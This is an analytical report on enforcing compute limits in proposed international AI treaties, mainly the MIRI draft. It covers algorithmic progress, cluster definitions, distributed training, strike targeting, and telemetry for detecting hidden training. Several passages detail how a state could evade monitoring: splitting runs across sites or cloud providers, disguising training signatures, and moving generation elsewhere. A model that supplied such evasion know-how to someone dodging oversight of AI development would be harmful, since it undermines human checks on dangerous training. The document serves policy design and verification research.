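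If that is right, much of what looked like yearly progress came from running a few good ideas at ever larger scale, and a cap would stop that progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme version in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing. Under this formula, a developer held at 10^24 FLOP could not match a model that had made full use of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, however long the treaty lasted.

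The same paper also gives a reason for doubt. Researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they were preparing for large runs, and under a cap they would look for methods that suit runs of 10^24. The experiments were also small. Epoch AI points out that the conclusions about large models are extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude, and the experiments did not cover better data or post-training.

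Some evidence comes from models nearer the proposed limit. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 (roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP by the parameter formula), but does much better on a broad test of knowledge. From this and other GPT models, Epoch AI derives a gain of two- to fivefold a year. The 500-fold gap would close in about nine years at the lower rate and four at the higher. One pair of models and one test are not conclusive, but they are the most direct comparison available, and they count against assuming no progress under a cap.

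### Sudden jumps and longer reasoning

A yearly average is a poor guide if progress comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite the transformer as an example and put its gain at 7.2-fold, or about two years of ordinary progress. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 77-fold gain at 2017 compute levels. A 77-fold jump would reduce the 500-fold gap to less than sevenfold, and progress of threefold a year would close the rest in under two years. The jump might also go unnoticed at first, since a method whose advantage grows with scale can look unimpressive in a small trial.

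Longer reasoning at inference is harder to cover with a compute limit because it adds nothing to the training total. Epoch AI reports that early reasoning models did about as well on science and mathematics tests as ordinary models with ten times the training compute. If a developer has already trained a 10^24 FLOP model to reason at length, longer running times or better software could raise it to the level of a 10^25 FLOP model without any state crossing a limit.

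Lowering the limit would not help, since the model already exists. The draft's list of approved techniques would not help either, because the draft defines the relevant methods as those that change a model's parameters and expressly excludes prompting. Scher and colleagues say that innovations making much better use of inference would pose a major risk to the agreement, and that once a model could do catastrophic harm merely by running, governments would have to control inference too, with more invasive measures. They propose stopping before such a model exists, but this leaves the treaty dependent on nobody finding a much better way to use existing models.

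Longer answers do take more compute, and *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* drew the objection that training compute is no longer a good measure of the resources a capability requires. This need for compute constrains a small group with a few chips much more than a state with large data centres, which is the kind of actor a threat of force is meant to deter.

### Lowering the limit on a schedule

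The simplest remedy is a ceiling that falls over time, as Yudkowsky proposed in 2023. To hold capability steady, the limit has to fall as fast as efficiency rises. If efficiency triples each year, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to about 3 × 10^23 after one year and 4 × 10^21 after five. If efficiency rises sixfold each year, the limit would have to fall to about 10^20 after five years. The ban threshold would drop below 10^22, the level at which the MIRI draft now begins monitoring, after a little over four years in the first case and about two and a half in the second.

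Monitoring would therefore have to cover ever smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues warn that it would eventually reach consumer computers. They doubt that anyone could monitor these and think that nobody should try. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden facilities to fail first, as training requires less hardware.

Drafters would also have to assume a rate of algorithmic improvement in advance. If they assumed threefold a year and the truth was tenfold, after three years a run at the limit would have 37 times the effective compute they intended. If they assumed tenfold and the truth was threefold, they would outlaw a great deal of harmless work. They could instead tie the schedule to measured progress, but that would require an agreed point of comparison. Gundlach and colleagues show that a single series of models can improve by 63 per cent a year relative to an LSTM and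 not at all relative to an ordinary transformer.

Even so, a schedule is fairer to individual states than the alternatives, because every government, inside or outside the treaty, can know years in advance when a given run will become unlawful. The treaty only has to specify whether a run is subject to the limit in force when it starts or when it finishes. Using the starting date makes compliance easier, but it would encourage developers to begin large runs just before each reduction, so the rule would also need a maximum duration for runs.

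### Letting a technical body revise it

The MIRI draft relies on judgement instead of a timetable. Its technical agency can propose new thresholds, and the agency's director can change them immediately if delay would be a security risk. An emergency change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The United States and China, the council's first members, each have a veto.

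This could respond to a jump that no schedule had allowed for, if the agency recognised it. Ho and colleagues tested how well benchmark scores reveal a sudden change of pace. In simulations with realistic noise, their method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. It also reported an acceleration in 38 per cent of the simulations that contained none, so a director who cut the limit on such evidence alone would often be wrong. They recommend the method only for flagging cases that need investigation.

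Suppose a member state is halfway through an approved run of 8 × 10^23 FLOP when the director lowers the ban to 5 × 10^23. The draft's article on training has no grace period. A state that finds a run above the threshold must report and halt it, and may resume only with the agency's approval. This is tolerable with inspectors on site. The developer saves a copy of the half-trained model and loses some weeks. If either great power vetoes the change, the old limit returns and the run can continue.

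A company with a smaller run may be worse off. Suppose the director lowers the monitoring threshold from 10^22 to 10^21 while a company is partway through a run of 5 × 10^21. The draft requires a report before a run begins, which is no longer possible. The company also has no written approval, because it never needed any, and the draft presumes that unauthorised training above its limits is aimed at superintelligence. An added sentence would fix this by exempting runs already under way, provided their owners report them within a few days.

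A state outside the treaty has no inspectors to consult and no veto, and may learn of the change from the news. If the coalition bombed its data centre on day 20 and the council rejected the new limit on day 30, the coalition would have gone to war over a limit that one of its own leading members did not accept. An emergency change can reasonably support a demand to halt training or admit inspectors. A revised limit should justify force only after the council has confirmed and announced it, and only against runs that begin after that. Some dangerous runs would finish before the revised limit could justify force, since 1,000 H100s can reach 10^24 FLOP in about the thirty days that the council has to decide.

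### Banning the research

The third remedy is to slow algorithmic improvement. The MIRI draft would prohibit or supervise research that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, while permitting work on particular applications such as drug discovery. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no alternative, because capability can still grow through better methods under a treaty that limits only computing power. Their argument assumed a threefold algorithmic gain each year. A month later, MIRI published the twentyfold guess for catching up, which makes the ban they propose more urgent and also reduces the safety margin in their own computing limit.

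Even a partly effective ban could slow progress. If it reduced the annual gain from sixfold to twofold, the 500-fold gap would take nine years to close instead of three and a half. The cap on training might also slow progress by itself. Gundlach and colleagues note that limits on compute make some improvements harder to discover as well as harder to use, because researchers cannot try them at the scale where they become useful. If most of the gain comes from better data, the ban would have to cover data too, and a better medical dataset is not easy to distinguish from a better general one.

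The draft provides for checking compliance through interviews with researchers, records of where they work, and auditors inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But these checks fail in a state that refuses entry, and a new training method can start as a few pages of mathematics and some small experiments. A breach of the research ban is therefore a poor trigger for a strike, and bombing a building would not erase people's knowledge of the method.

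A run's legal status under the ban can also change even if its compute does not, because the agency can revise its list of approved techniques for runs above 10^22 FLOP. If the agency removes a technique that a developer is already using, a member state can stop the run and ask the inspectors what to do. If the run is in a state outside the treaty, its code and chips would be the same as the day before, and so would satellite images of the site.

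## Setting a limit on cluster size, and the problem of distributed training

A limit on hardware avoids part of this difficulty, because the chips have to be in place before the run begins. A developer needs months to buy them, build a data center and connect the power. Other governments can use that time to count the chips, at least roughly, and to object before training starts.

Advanced chips also come from very few suppliers, while algorithms have no comparable bottleneck. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that sits beside them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that governments could track every new AI chip from the factory to its data centre.

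The drawback of a hardware limit is that it restricts what an owner could do, regardless of what the owner is doing. A cloud company and a secret superintelligence project may own the same number and type of chips.

### The proposed limits

Three of the four proposals that include a limit on training compute also include one on computing speed. The figures below are from Koopmanschap and Barten's list, with the approximate number of H100-equivalents in brackets.

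| Proposal | Licence or monitoring above | Ban above |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI draft agreement) | 16 H100-equivalents | None, if inspectors monitor the site |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^17 FLOP/s (100) | 10^19 FLOP/s (10,000) |
| Aguirre | 10^18 FLOP/s (1,000) | 10^20 FLOP/s (100,000) |

A limit of 10^20 operations a second equals about 100,000 chips if the treaty counts 16-bit operations and about 50,000 if it counts 8-bit ones. The MIRI draft avoids this ambiguity by stating its limit in H100-equivalents.

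Aguirre would ban training above 10^27 FLOP, as would Miotti and colleagues, but their limits on cluster speed give very different amounts of warning. A cluster running nonstop at Aguirre's maximum speed would reach 10^27 FLOP in 10^7 seconds, or just under four months. At the maximum speed that Miotti and colleagues allow, it would take a little over three years.

Some companies already own more computing power than either proposal allows. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the largest data centres, such as Anthropic's site at New Carlisle, at about 300,000 H100-equivalents. That is three times Aguirre's limit and 30 times the limit of Miotti and colleagues. Aguirre's limit applies to the speed at which one AI system runs, so the owner of such a site could perhaps comply by dividing the chips among several separate systems. This would not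 change the buildings or the power use that an outside observer sees.

The United States once used Aguirre's number for a much milder purpose. Executive Order 14110 required reports on any data centre that could perform 10^20 operations a second and had internal links of 100 gigabits a second, according to *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a guide by the law firm Fenwick. The order counted only chips in a single data centre.

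### What counts as one cluster

The MIRI draft has a much wider definition. It gives member states 120 days to move every "covered chip cluster" into a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Whether a set of chips is a covered cluster depends on its size and how the chips are connected.

A cluster exceeds the size limit if it computes faster than 16 H100s or has more than 1,280 gigabytes of total memory, which is the amount 16 H100s have between them. Seventeen of Nvidia's older 80-gigabyte A100 chips would exceed the memory limit, although together they are only about as fast as five H100s. Scher and colleagues added the memory limit to make it harder to train a model on many small clusters at once.

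Chips count as connected if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers add up to more than 25 gigabits a second, or if their owners have networked them "to perform workloads together".

Chips can meet the first condition without being connected to one another. The draft gives the example of three servers with eight H100s each in one building, which together form a covered cluster of 24 chips. The servers could belong to three unrelated companies. The draft does not specify whether chips in separate buildings on one campus are also "physically co-located", which matters when a hosting company rents space to hundreds of small customers.

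The drafters chose 25 gigabits a second because it is faster than internet connections outside data centres, so the rule would not catch people at home. But many commercial data centres have faster outside connections than that for ordinary reasons. On a literal reading, three eight-chip servers in three cities could count as one covered cluster merely because each is in a well-connected building.

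The third condition sets no minimum connection speed, so it covers chips at distant sites that exchange data slowly, provided they work on the same job. The job does not have to be training, so the condition could cover volunteer science projects such as Folding@home, which simulates proteins on volunteers' computers. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that Folding@home had about 280,000 graphics chips at its peak. The draft's definition of AI chips includes other hardware that people can effectively repurpose for AI, so the project would arguably have counted as an undeclared cluster. The drafters describe their numbers as best guesses and could easily exclude such projects in an annex, but they would need to do so before anyone attached a threat of force to the definition.

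### How long a forbidden run would take

The number 16 comes partly from the price, about $500,000 in 2025, which few private people would spend on chips. It also comes from the two-year running time mentioned earlier, which assumes 8-bit training at half the chips' rated speed. Scher and colleagues call those assumptions realistic but optimistic. The same assumptions give these times for larger clusters and higher limits:

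| H100s | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years | 2,000 years |
| 100 | 4 months | 32 years | 320 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3.2 years | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | under 3 hours | 12 days | 4 months |

(The 16-bit examples given earlier, at 40 per cent of rated speed, take two and a half times as long.)

The drafters leave clusters of up to 16 chips alone because the training run would take two years on 16 chips, which they consider slow enough. The same run would take just over a day on 10,000 chips, a cluster size that Miotti and colleagues would permit under licence.

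Suppose a coalition needs a month to detect a run, confirm what it is, issue a warning and decide what to do. To be sure of having that month before anyone reached 10^24 FLOP, it would have to limit clusters to about 390 H100s. These would have cost about $12 million in 2025, which universities, hospital groups and medium-sized companies could afford. Two cabinets of newer chips would come close to the limit, since one Nvidia GB200 NVL72 cabinet, with 72 chips, is about as fast as 180 H100s.

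A cluster of 390 H100s draws roughly 0.4 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide above 0.1 megawatts, and 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts. Ten megawatts is enough for about 10,000 H100s. These figures include data centres of every kind, many of which would have held few AI chips, but they indicate roughly how many sites could power a cluster of a given size. A hardware limit low enough to prevent a run of 10^24 FLOP covers a great many ordinary businesses. For a training limit of 10^26 FLOP, the same month of warning would allow clusters of 39,000 H100s, which far fewer organisations own.

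Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if a treaty lets large data centres keep running existing models, a state that decides to break the treaty already has the chips and can start training at once. Destroying the world's AI chips and the factories that make them would lengthen the delay to perhaps a decade. The drafters preferred to keep the chips because people benefit from using them, and they rely on inspections and on the will to enforce the treaty. With 100,000 chips in one place, enforcers would have to act within three hours to stop a run at 10^24 FLOP. The hardware limit is therefore more useful for deciding in advance which sites must admit inspectors than for detecting training when it starts.

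### Training one model at several sites

A limit on the size of each cluster also assumes that a developer needs one large cluster to train a large model. That used to be nearly true, because the chips have to exchange results constantly. They process a batch of data, work out how to improve the model, and share the improvement before starting the next batch. They repeat this cycle several times a second, according to *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, an article from Transformer, a news site on AI policy.

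The simplest way to use several sites is data parallelism. Each site holds a complete copy of the model and trains it on a different part of the data. After every batch, the sites average their corrections to keep the copies identical. This requires sending a lot of data, because each set of corrections contains one number for every parameter. Epoch AI calculated that for a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, each exchange would take about eight days over home internet connections that upload 60 megabits a second. The training needs about 235,000 exchanges, so it would take around 5,000 years.

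In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training. Each site trains its own copy of the model alone, for up to 500 steps in their experiments, then sends only the overall change since the last exchange. The changes from all the sites are combined into one update, and every site receives the new model before training resumes. Exchanging every 500 steps instead of every step cuts the data sent to about a five-hundredth. On the same home connection, the 5,000 years in Epoch AI's example would become ten. Data centres have much faster connections, and developers can save more time by sending each number with fewer bits, leaving out the smallest changes, or continuing to train while the data is in transit.

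Training this way loses some quality, because the copies drift apart between exchanges. Epoch AI reports experiments in which going from one site to eight had the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If the loss keeps growing at that rate, 20 sites would together need about 1.8 times as much compute as a single site to get the same result, and 10,000 sites would need about six times as much. Nobody has tested this on the largest models, and Epoch AI warns that developers have not yet tried many of the newer techniques at scale or together.

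Splitting a run among 20 sites therefore makes it slower and more expensive for a wealthy developer, but not impossible. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a run that needs 100,000 H100s, divided among 20 data centres with 5,000 each. For illustration, it assumes that this costs 30 per cent more than training at one site, and judges that a state determined to break an agreement could easily afford it. On the assumptions in the table above, such a run to the equivalent of 10^26 FLOP would take 12 days at a single site, 15 days with the 30 per cent penalty and 21 days with the larger one. Each of the 20 sites would be half the size that Miotti and colleagues permit.

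Reinforcement learning is even easier to distribute. Most of the compute goes into generating attempts, which separate sites can do with a slightly outdated copy of the model. In 2025 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 this way, starting from an existing model with 32 billion parameters and using more than 800 machines or groups of machines. Generating attempts used four times as much compute as learning from them. The experiment was only a partial success, because later tests suggested that INTELLECT-2 was worse than the model it started from. Kryś and colleagues note that the cause may be parts of the method other than the distribution.

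### How large distributed runs have become

The large companies have trained models across several data centres for years, for reasons unrelated to treaties. Kryś and colleagues estimate that the largest runs in 2025 needed well over 100 megawatts, and cite projections of five gigawatts or more by 2030, which is hard to obtain in one place. Google trained Gemini 1.5 and OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 at more than one site, but neither company has published the distances between its sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites public estimates that an early Gemini model was trained on 12 to 19 groups of 4,096 chips in an unknown number of data centres. Epoch AI compares the largest model of the first Gemini generation to a run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, 20 times the limit in the MIRI draft.

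By the end of 2025, Microsoft, Google and others were building gigawatt-sized data centres and linking them. Such companies can lay or rent dedicated fibre-optic cable, so they have less need to save bandwidth than volunteers do. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlined a ten-gigawatt run across a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometres, but predicted that developers would build single sites of several gigawatts first.

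Runs over the ordinary internet are much smaller. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, from 2024, has 10 billion parameters and took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP on chips on several continents. The sites trained separately for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent seven minutes exchanging results. Epoch AI rates the model about equal to an ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same period that used a similar amount of compute. INTELLECT-1 was one of the three largest such runs by December 2025, along with an 8-billion-parameter model from Pluralis Research and a 40-billion-parameter one from Nous Research. The three used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the compute in the leading companies' runs. At that time, Covenant AI was training a 72-billion-parameter model in the same way.

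Kryś and colleagues call these internet projects "decentralised" when volunteers supply the chips and nobody is in charge, and "distributed" when one organisation coordinates the run. No project was fully decentralised by mid-2025. The two kinds of run face different limits.

Volunteers are short of chips. Epoch AI finds that the largest internet training runs have grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the leading companies. If both rates continued, the internet projects would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI concludes that they will not do so this decade. It uses two earlier networks to estimate how many chips volunteers might gather. Folding@home at its peak could have performed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. Bitcoin's equipment is worth about $30 billion, and the same money spent on AI chips would allow a run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP.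 The internet projects might therefore grow to between 30 and 3,000 times their present capacity, and the current pace could last three to six years.

These comparisons are loose. Kryś and colleagues warn that Folding@home's raw speed doesn't carry over to AI, which is a very different kind of work, and Bitcoin miners buy equipment because it earns them money. Even so, the forecast is less reassuring for a treaty with a low limit. For the MIRI draft, it matters whether internet projects can reach 10^24 FLOP, regardless of the leading companies' scale. By the end of 2025, the largest project had come within a factor of two of that figure. Covenant AI's network was running at about 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s, and if it could sustain that speed, it would pass 10^24 FLOP in 13 days.

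A hostile state is in a different position from the volunteers. It can buy or make chips, pay for cable and order its companies to cooperate. The shortage that Epoch AI's forecast depends on would not hold it back, and it would accept some wasted compute. So the evidence that volunteers will stay behind gives little reason to expect the same of a hostile state, which is the opponent that a threat of force is meant to deter.

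### One cluster in law, twenty from above

Under the third condition in the MIRI draft, the 20 data centres in the earlier example count as one cluster of 100,000 chips. Satellite images would show 20 separate buildings, each of which might be an ordinary data centre. With 5,000 chips, each is also too small for outsiders to find reliably. Analysts who did find all 20 would still have to show that the data centres were being used to train the same model.

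The American executive order had the opposite weakness. Its rule applied to a single data centre with fast internal links and did not add up sites that worked together. Such a narrow definition is easier to apply from outside, because an outsider can at least locate a data centre, but it is also easier to avoid. Widening it to prevent avoidance makes it depend on facts that only the operators and their inspectors know.

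Inspectors can handle the wide definition reasonably well, because they can read the operators' records, check where the cables lead and measure the traffic on them. Barnett suggests that outsiders could ask internet service providers to look for patterns of data transfer typical of distributed training, though he thinks a competent adversary might defeat this. There is less traffic to find when the sites communicate only once every half hour or so. Kryś and colleagues add that cloud computing providers would have to share information about their customers to notice that several of them were running parts of one job.

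Cloud computing creates another problem, because a training run can be divided among several providers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this with dividing a large cash deposit into small ones to avoid a bank's reporting rule. A bank clerk who accepts one of the small deposits has done nothing wrong, and a company could likewise own one of the 20 sites without knowing that its customer was taking part in a forbidden run. The site might be in a neutral country or even a member of the coalition. A threat against states that build clusters above a certain size does not fit this case, because no state has built one.

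The MIRI draft also treats members and outsiders differently. A member state that keeps an undeclared cluster breaks the treaty, but it is not thereby presumed to be aiming at superintelligence, because that presumption is tied to the limits on training. For states outside the treaty, the draft comes closer to making the hardware itself a reason for force. Its first article reserves for members the right to own or operate chips that could lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them, and the drafters' commentary lists possessing such chips "without a protective response from other states" as a benefit of joining. An outsider with three eight-chip servers in a university basement would technically have hardware reserved for members. Scher and colleagues surely do not intend a strike in that case, but the draft gives no higher number of chips at which an outsider's hardware would become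 a reason for force.

### What a strike could be aimed at

With data parallelism, every site holds a complete copy of the model, so losing one site does not end the run. If an attacker destroys k of n equal sites, the rest of the run takes n ÷ (n − k) times as long. Destroying five of 20 sites adds a third to the remaining time, and destroying ten doubles it. If a 21-day run lost ten of its 20 sites on day 10, the other ten could finish it in about three more weeks. To stop the run, the attacker would have to find and destroy nearly all the sites, and would need evidence good enough to justify force against each one.

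The coordinator is a more obvious target, since most distributed runs still have one server that combines the updates or one organisation that assigns the work. But the server's job is mostly done by software, which a well-prepared developer could move to another site. A true peer-to-peer network has no coordinator, and if some machines drop out, the rest reorganise and continue training. Kryś and colleagues describe this as a threat to "shutdownability", a government's ability to stop a dangerous system once it decides to.

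An attacker could instead cut the cables between the sites or the power that supplies them. Both serve many other customers, and the harm to hospitals, banks and households would be hard to defend when the purpose was to delay a training run. Cutting cables may not delay the run, because methods such as DiLoCo work over slow connections and the sites could use whichever ones remained. The chip industry is concentrated enough to be vulnerable, but its main factories are in Taiwan and South Korea. Bombing them would punish countries that had broken no rule, and chips already in use would keep working. Export controls can restrict the supply of new chips without an attack.

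A threat against large sites also gives states a reason to avoid having them. Even a government with nothing to hide might prefer 20 modest data centres to one large one if it believed that others were ready to bomb the large one. The threat would then encourage states to spread out their chips, which makes the limit difficult to enforce. MIRI's draft treaty tries to push its members the other way. It forbids them to split up clusters to escape the definition and allows the treaty's technical agency to make them gather their chips in fewer places. The draft says openly that chips in a few known places are easier to watch and, if necessary, to disable. A member might accept that vulnerability in return for the same concession from its rivals, but a state outside the treaty has no reason to.

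### What hardware rules can still do

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require total control of the world's computing infrastructure, which is unrealistic at best. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls this the strongest sceptical position in the literature, and warns that large training runs could become harder to detect within a decade if distributed training keeps growing.

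Mueller underrates the fact that distributed training changes where the chips are but does not reduce the number required, and if anything increases it. Kryś and colleagues make this point in defence of export controls on chips. They expect whoever has the most chips to keep a large advantage, however developers connect them.

Limits on bandwidth are useful mainly inside monitored sites, because nobody can check that an operator elsewhere has obeyed them. The MIRI draft would allow its technical agency to restrict the speed of the links between chips, and between the chips and the rest of the data centre, so that the chips could answer users' questions but could not easily train a model. If a method such as DiLoCo needs a five-hundredth of the usual communication, a limit designed for ordinary training would have to be lower by a similar factor to have the same effect. The lower limit may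 be tolerable for a site that produces only text, which takes up little bandwidth, but less so for one that produces video.

A limit on each site's memory would also limit the size of the model, as long as every site has to hold a complete copy of it and the working data for training it. Barnett suggests that a maximum memory for unmonitored clusters might be enough to deal with distributed training. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) recommends a memory threshold among other countermeasures, including chip tracking and protection for whistleblowers. But some developers have begun to divide the model itself among sites, so that no site has to hold all of it. Pluralis trained its 8-billion-parameter model this way. The model is small, and the method requires the sites to communicate more regularly, but a memory limit will become less effective if the method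 works at a larger scale.

Barnett's fallback is to lower the size limit for unmonitored clusters. As the limit falls, the number of clusters to monitor rises quickly, and so does the intrusion on people who own them for harmless reasons. If the limit fell from 16 H100s to eight, which the drafters mention as a possibility, a single standard server would reach it.

Chip tracking is the method least affected by distributed training, because it does not depend on how the chips are connected. A chip tracked from the factory is on the register whether it ends up in a hall with 100,000 others or in a rack with seven. The main gap is chips sold before tracking began. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner. They think investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million unaccounted for. If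 all of those were as fast as an H100 and one state controlled them, they could reach 10^27 FLOP in under two weeks. This is an extreme case, since the missing chips surely belong to many different owners, but a thousandth of them could reach 10^24 FLOP in the same time.

For outsiders, a coalition could instead limit the total number of unmonitored AI chips in a country, regardless of cluster size. Scher and colleagues come close to this when they argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. A state could not get around a national limit by dividing its chips among more buildings, and officials could estimate the total from production, imports and known smuggling without finding every site. The estimate would be rough for a country such as China, which makes some of its own chips. A very low limit on the total would also cover the same universities and companies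 as a low limit on cluster size.

Exceeding a national total would be a reasonable ground for export controls or a demand for inspections, but a poor one for a strike, because the total does not show which building is being used for forbidden activity. Even a full register of chips and their addresses would not show whether the chips at a given address were training a new model or running an old one.

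## Telling forbidden training from permitted computing

An H100 chip can train a model one day and run one for customers the next. The MIRI draft agreement bans large new training runs but lets people keep using existing models, so enforcing it requires finding out whether a set of chips is training a model or running one. Scher and colleagues make this distinction the starting point of chip monitoring.

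### How the two kinds of work differ

When a model answers a question, the chip does only a forward pass, which runs the text through the parameters to predict the next token. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to correct each parameter, and an optimiser update, which makes the corrections. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, conclude that training on a text takes about three times as much energy as running the model on it, because of the backward pass. Training also fills memory with the corrections and the optimiser's records of earlier ones, while a chip that serves users uses that memory for the conversations in progress.

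In a large training run, all the chips pause together after each step to exchange corrections, so their power use rises and falls in a regular cycle. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses published figures of about one cycle a second, with power falling by about 30 per cent during the exchange. Chips that serve users have no common cycle, because requests arrive and finish at different times and the software constantly regroups them.

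| | Training | Answering users | Who could observe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power from second to second | Regular rise and fall | Irregular | Someone with a fast meter on the site's supply |
| Traffic between servers | Heavy, in regular bursts | Usually lighter | Someone with access to the internal cables |
| Traffic leaving the site | Little | A steady flow of answers | The network operator, perhaps a spy agency |
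| Memory | Model, corrections, optimiser records | Model, conversations in progress | Someone who can read the chips |

Satellite images show none of these differences. Estimates of a site's average power or heat indicate how hard the chips are working, but not what they are computing. The once-a-second cycle is large enough that grid operators treat it as an engineering problem, so an electricity company might notice it. A foreign government would need detailed data from the company. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, detection worked with a meter that took two readings a second, but fell to about a third of cases when each reading averaged a full second.

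Outgoing traffic is easier to observe from a distance, but it is weak evidence of whether a site is training a model. A site that sends out very little data may be training, or it may be running a finished model for internal work, such as sorting a company's archives or testing the model on a large set of questions.

### How well monitors can recognise training

The prospects are much better with access to the site. Several experiments in 2026 tested whether a monitor could recognise training without reading code or data. Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as temperature, power and memory use. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 chip. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a similar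 probe but compared the current only with recordings of work that the owner had declared.

| Test | Setting | Ordinary conditions | Disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine types of chip, up to eight chips at once | 98.2% accuracy; about 3% of other work flagged as training | 43–87% recognised in the hardest cases |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One chip | 97% accuracy | 48–88% recognised in the hardest case, at least 98% with an added rule |
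| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated meter for a whole site | At least 96% of runs detected, at 1% false alarms | In the hardest case, 87% of runs detected within a day, at 0.1% false alarms |
| Kimpson | One chip, one small model | One alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work | At least 99.9% of five-second recordings flagged |

Rahman and Tajdari alternated between devising ways to disguise training and retraining their classifier, the program that sorts the readings into training and other work. The lowest figures come from evaders who had studied an earlier version of the classifier, which an intelligence service might also be able to do. Training spread over several chips was easier to catch, at 99.6 per cent or better, because the exchanges between chips revealed it. This is encouraging because a forbidden run needs many chips, but a result from eight chips may not hold for 10,000.

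Their method also depends on readings that pass through software the owner controls, so the owner could report false ones. A probe outside the chip avoids this. Gargiulo and Kulp found that the optimiser update was the easiest part of training to recognise. They expect its speed to depend on memory rather than arithmetic, which would explain why the chip's power dips briefly. The disguises they tried slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. A determined state might accept that, but it would need more chips or more time. The probe requires physical access and probably continuous supervision by the regulator.

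A single meter on the site's power supply would be far more practical than a probe on each of 100,000 chips, but the evidence that it would work is the weakest. Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a large facility and generated all their data from a mathematical model. They based the training part of the model on published figures but built the inference part themselves and have not checked it against real sites.

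They also warn that the meter detects a periodic schedule, not training itself. Servers that only read prompts can produce a similar rhythm under steady load, as can bulk evaluation of a finished model, and both are lawful. Some programs unrelated to AI also repeat a similar cycle.

### Training that consists mostly of inference

Reinforcement learning makes the physical difference between training and inference smaller, because the model has to generate responses before it can learn from them, and generating them is inference. In the method that *CTRL* (2026) describes, the model generates several responses to each question in a batch before every update. With 100 questions and eight responses to each, the chips generate 800 responses for one update.

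For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) reports that generation takes at least 50 per cent of the running time, and *SRT* (2026) reports an average of 65 per cent over four training methods. *ROSE* (2026) reports more than 70 per cent. *SortedRL* (2026) says generation can take 70 per cent of computing resources when responses run to 16,000 tokens, and predicts that this share will grow as models learn to carry out longer tasks.

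*CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) gives the most detailed figures, for two models with 8 billion and 30 billion parameters. In the first stage of reinforcement learning, generation took 37 per cent of the time for the smaller model and 23 per cent for the larger. In the second stage, where the responses were longer, it took 81 and 87 per cent. The second stage used 1,697 chip-hours, the first stage 44, and all the developers' other training 327. All of these are small open models, and generation's share of the time could be different for the largest models of the leading companies.

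An activity's share of running time can also differ from its share of operations. Generating a token takes two operations per parameter and learning from it takes six, so a model that learned once from every token it generated would spend only a quarter of its operations on generation, even if generation took most of the time. Generation is slow because the chips keep fetching parameters from memory. A monitor that records how the chips spend their time therefore doesn't directly measure operations, which are what a limit on training compute applies to.

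In their experiments with current probes, Gargiulo and Kulp, like Kimpson, tested forms of fine-tuning in which updates come every few seconds, and they scored five-second recordings. But in the second stage of *CantoneseLLM v2*, a typical step for the larger model lasted 889 seconds, of which 770 were generation, so most five-second recordings from those chips would contain only inference. Even the five-minute recordings that Kimpson and colleagues simulated could fall entirely between two updates. A monitor that runs continuously may still catch the updates if they happen on chips it covers.

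The text generation in a training run may happen at a different site from the parameter updates. Production systems already hand generation to separate software built for inference, according to *NgramRL* (2026), and *ROSE* runs it on chips that also serve users. A site that only generates text for training regularly receives a new version of the model and sends back text, but never updates a parameter. Inspectors could correctly report that the site does only inference, even though it does most of the computation for a forbidden training run. To recognize its role in training, they would need to know where the text goes.

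### Checking work against a declaration

Alternatively, the owner could declare all the work on the chips, and a monitor could look for anything else. Kimpson tested this by recording the current while a chip did declared work, fitting a statistical model to the recordings, and setting it to raise an alarm when the current looked different. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training that he had hidden among declared inference on the test day, with a median delay of three seconds.

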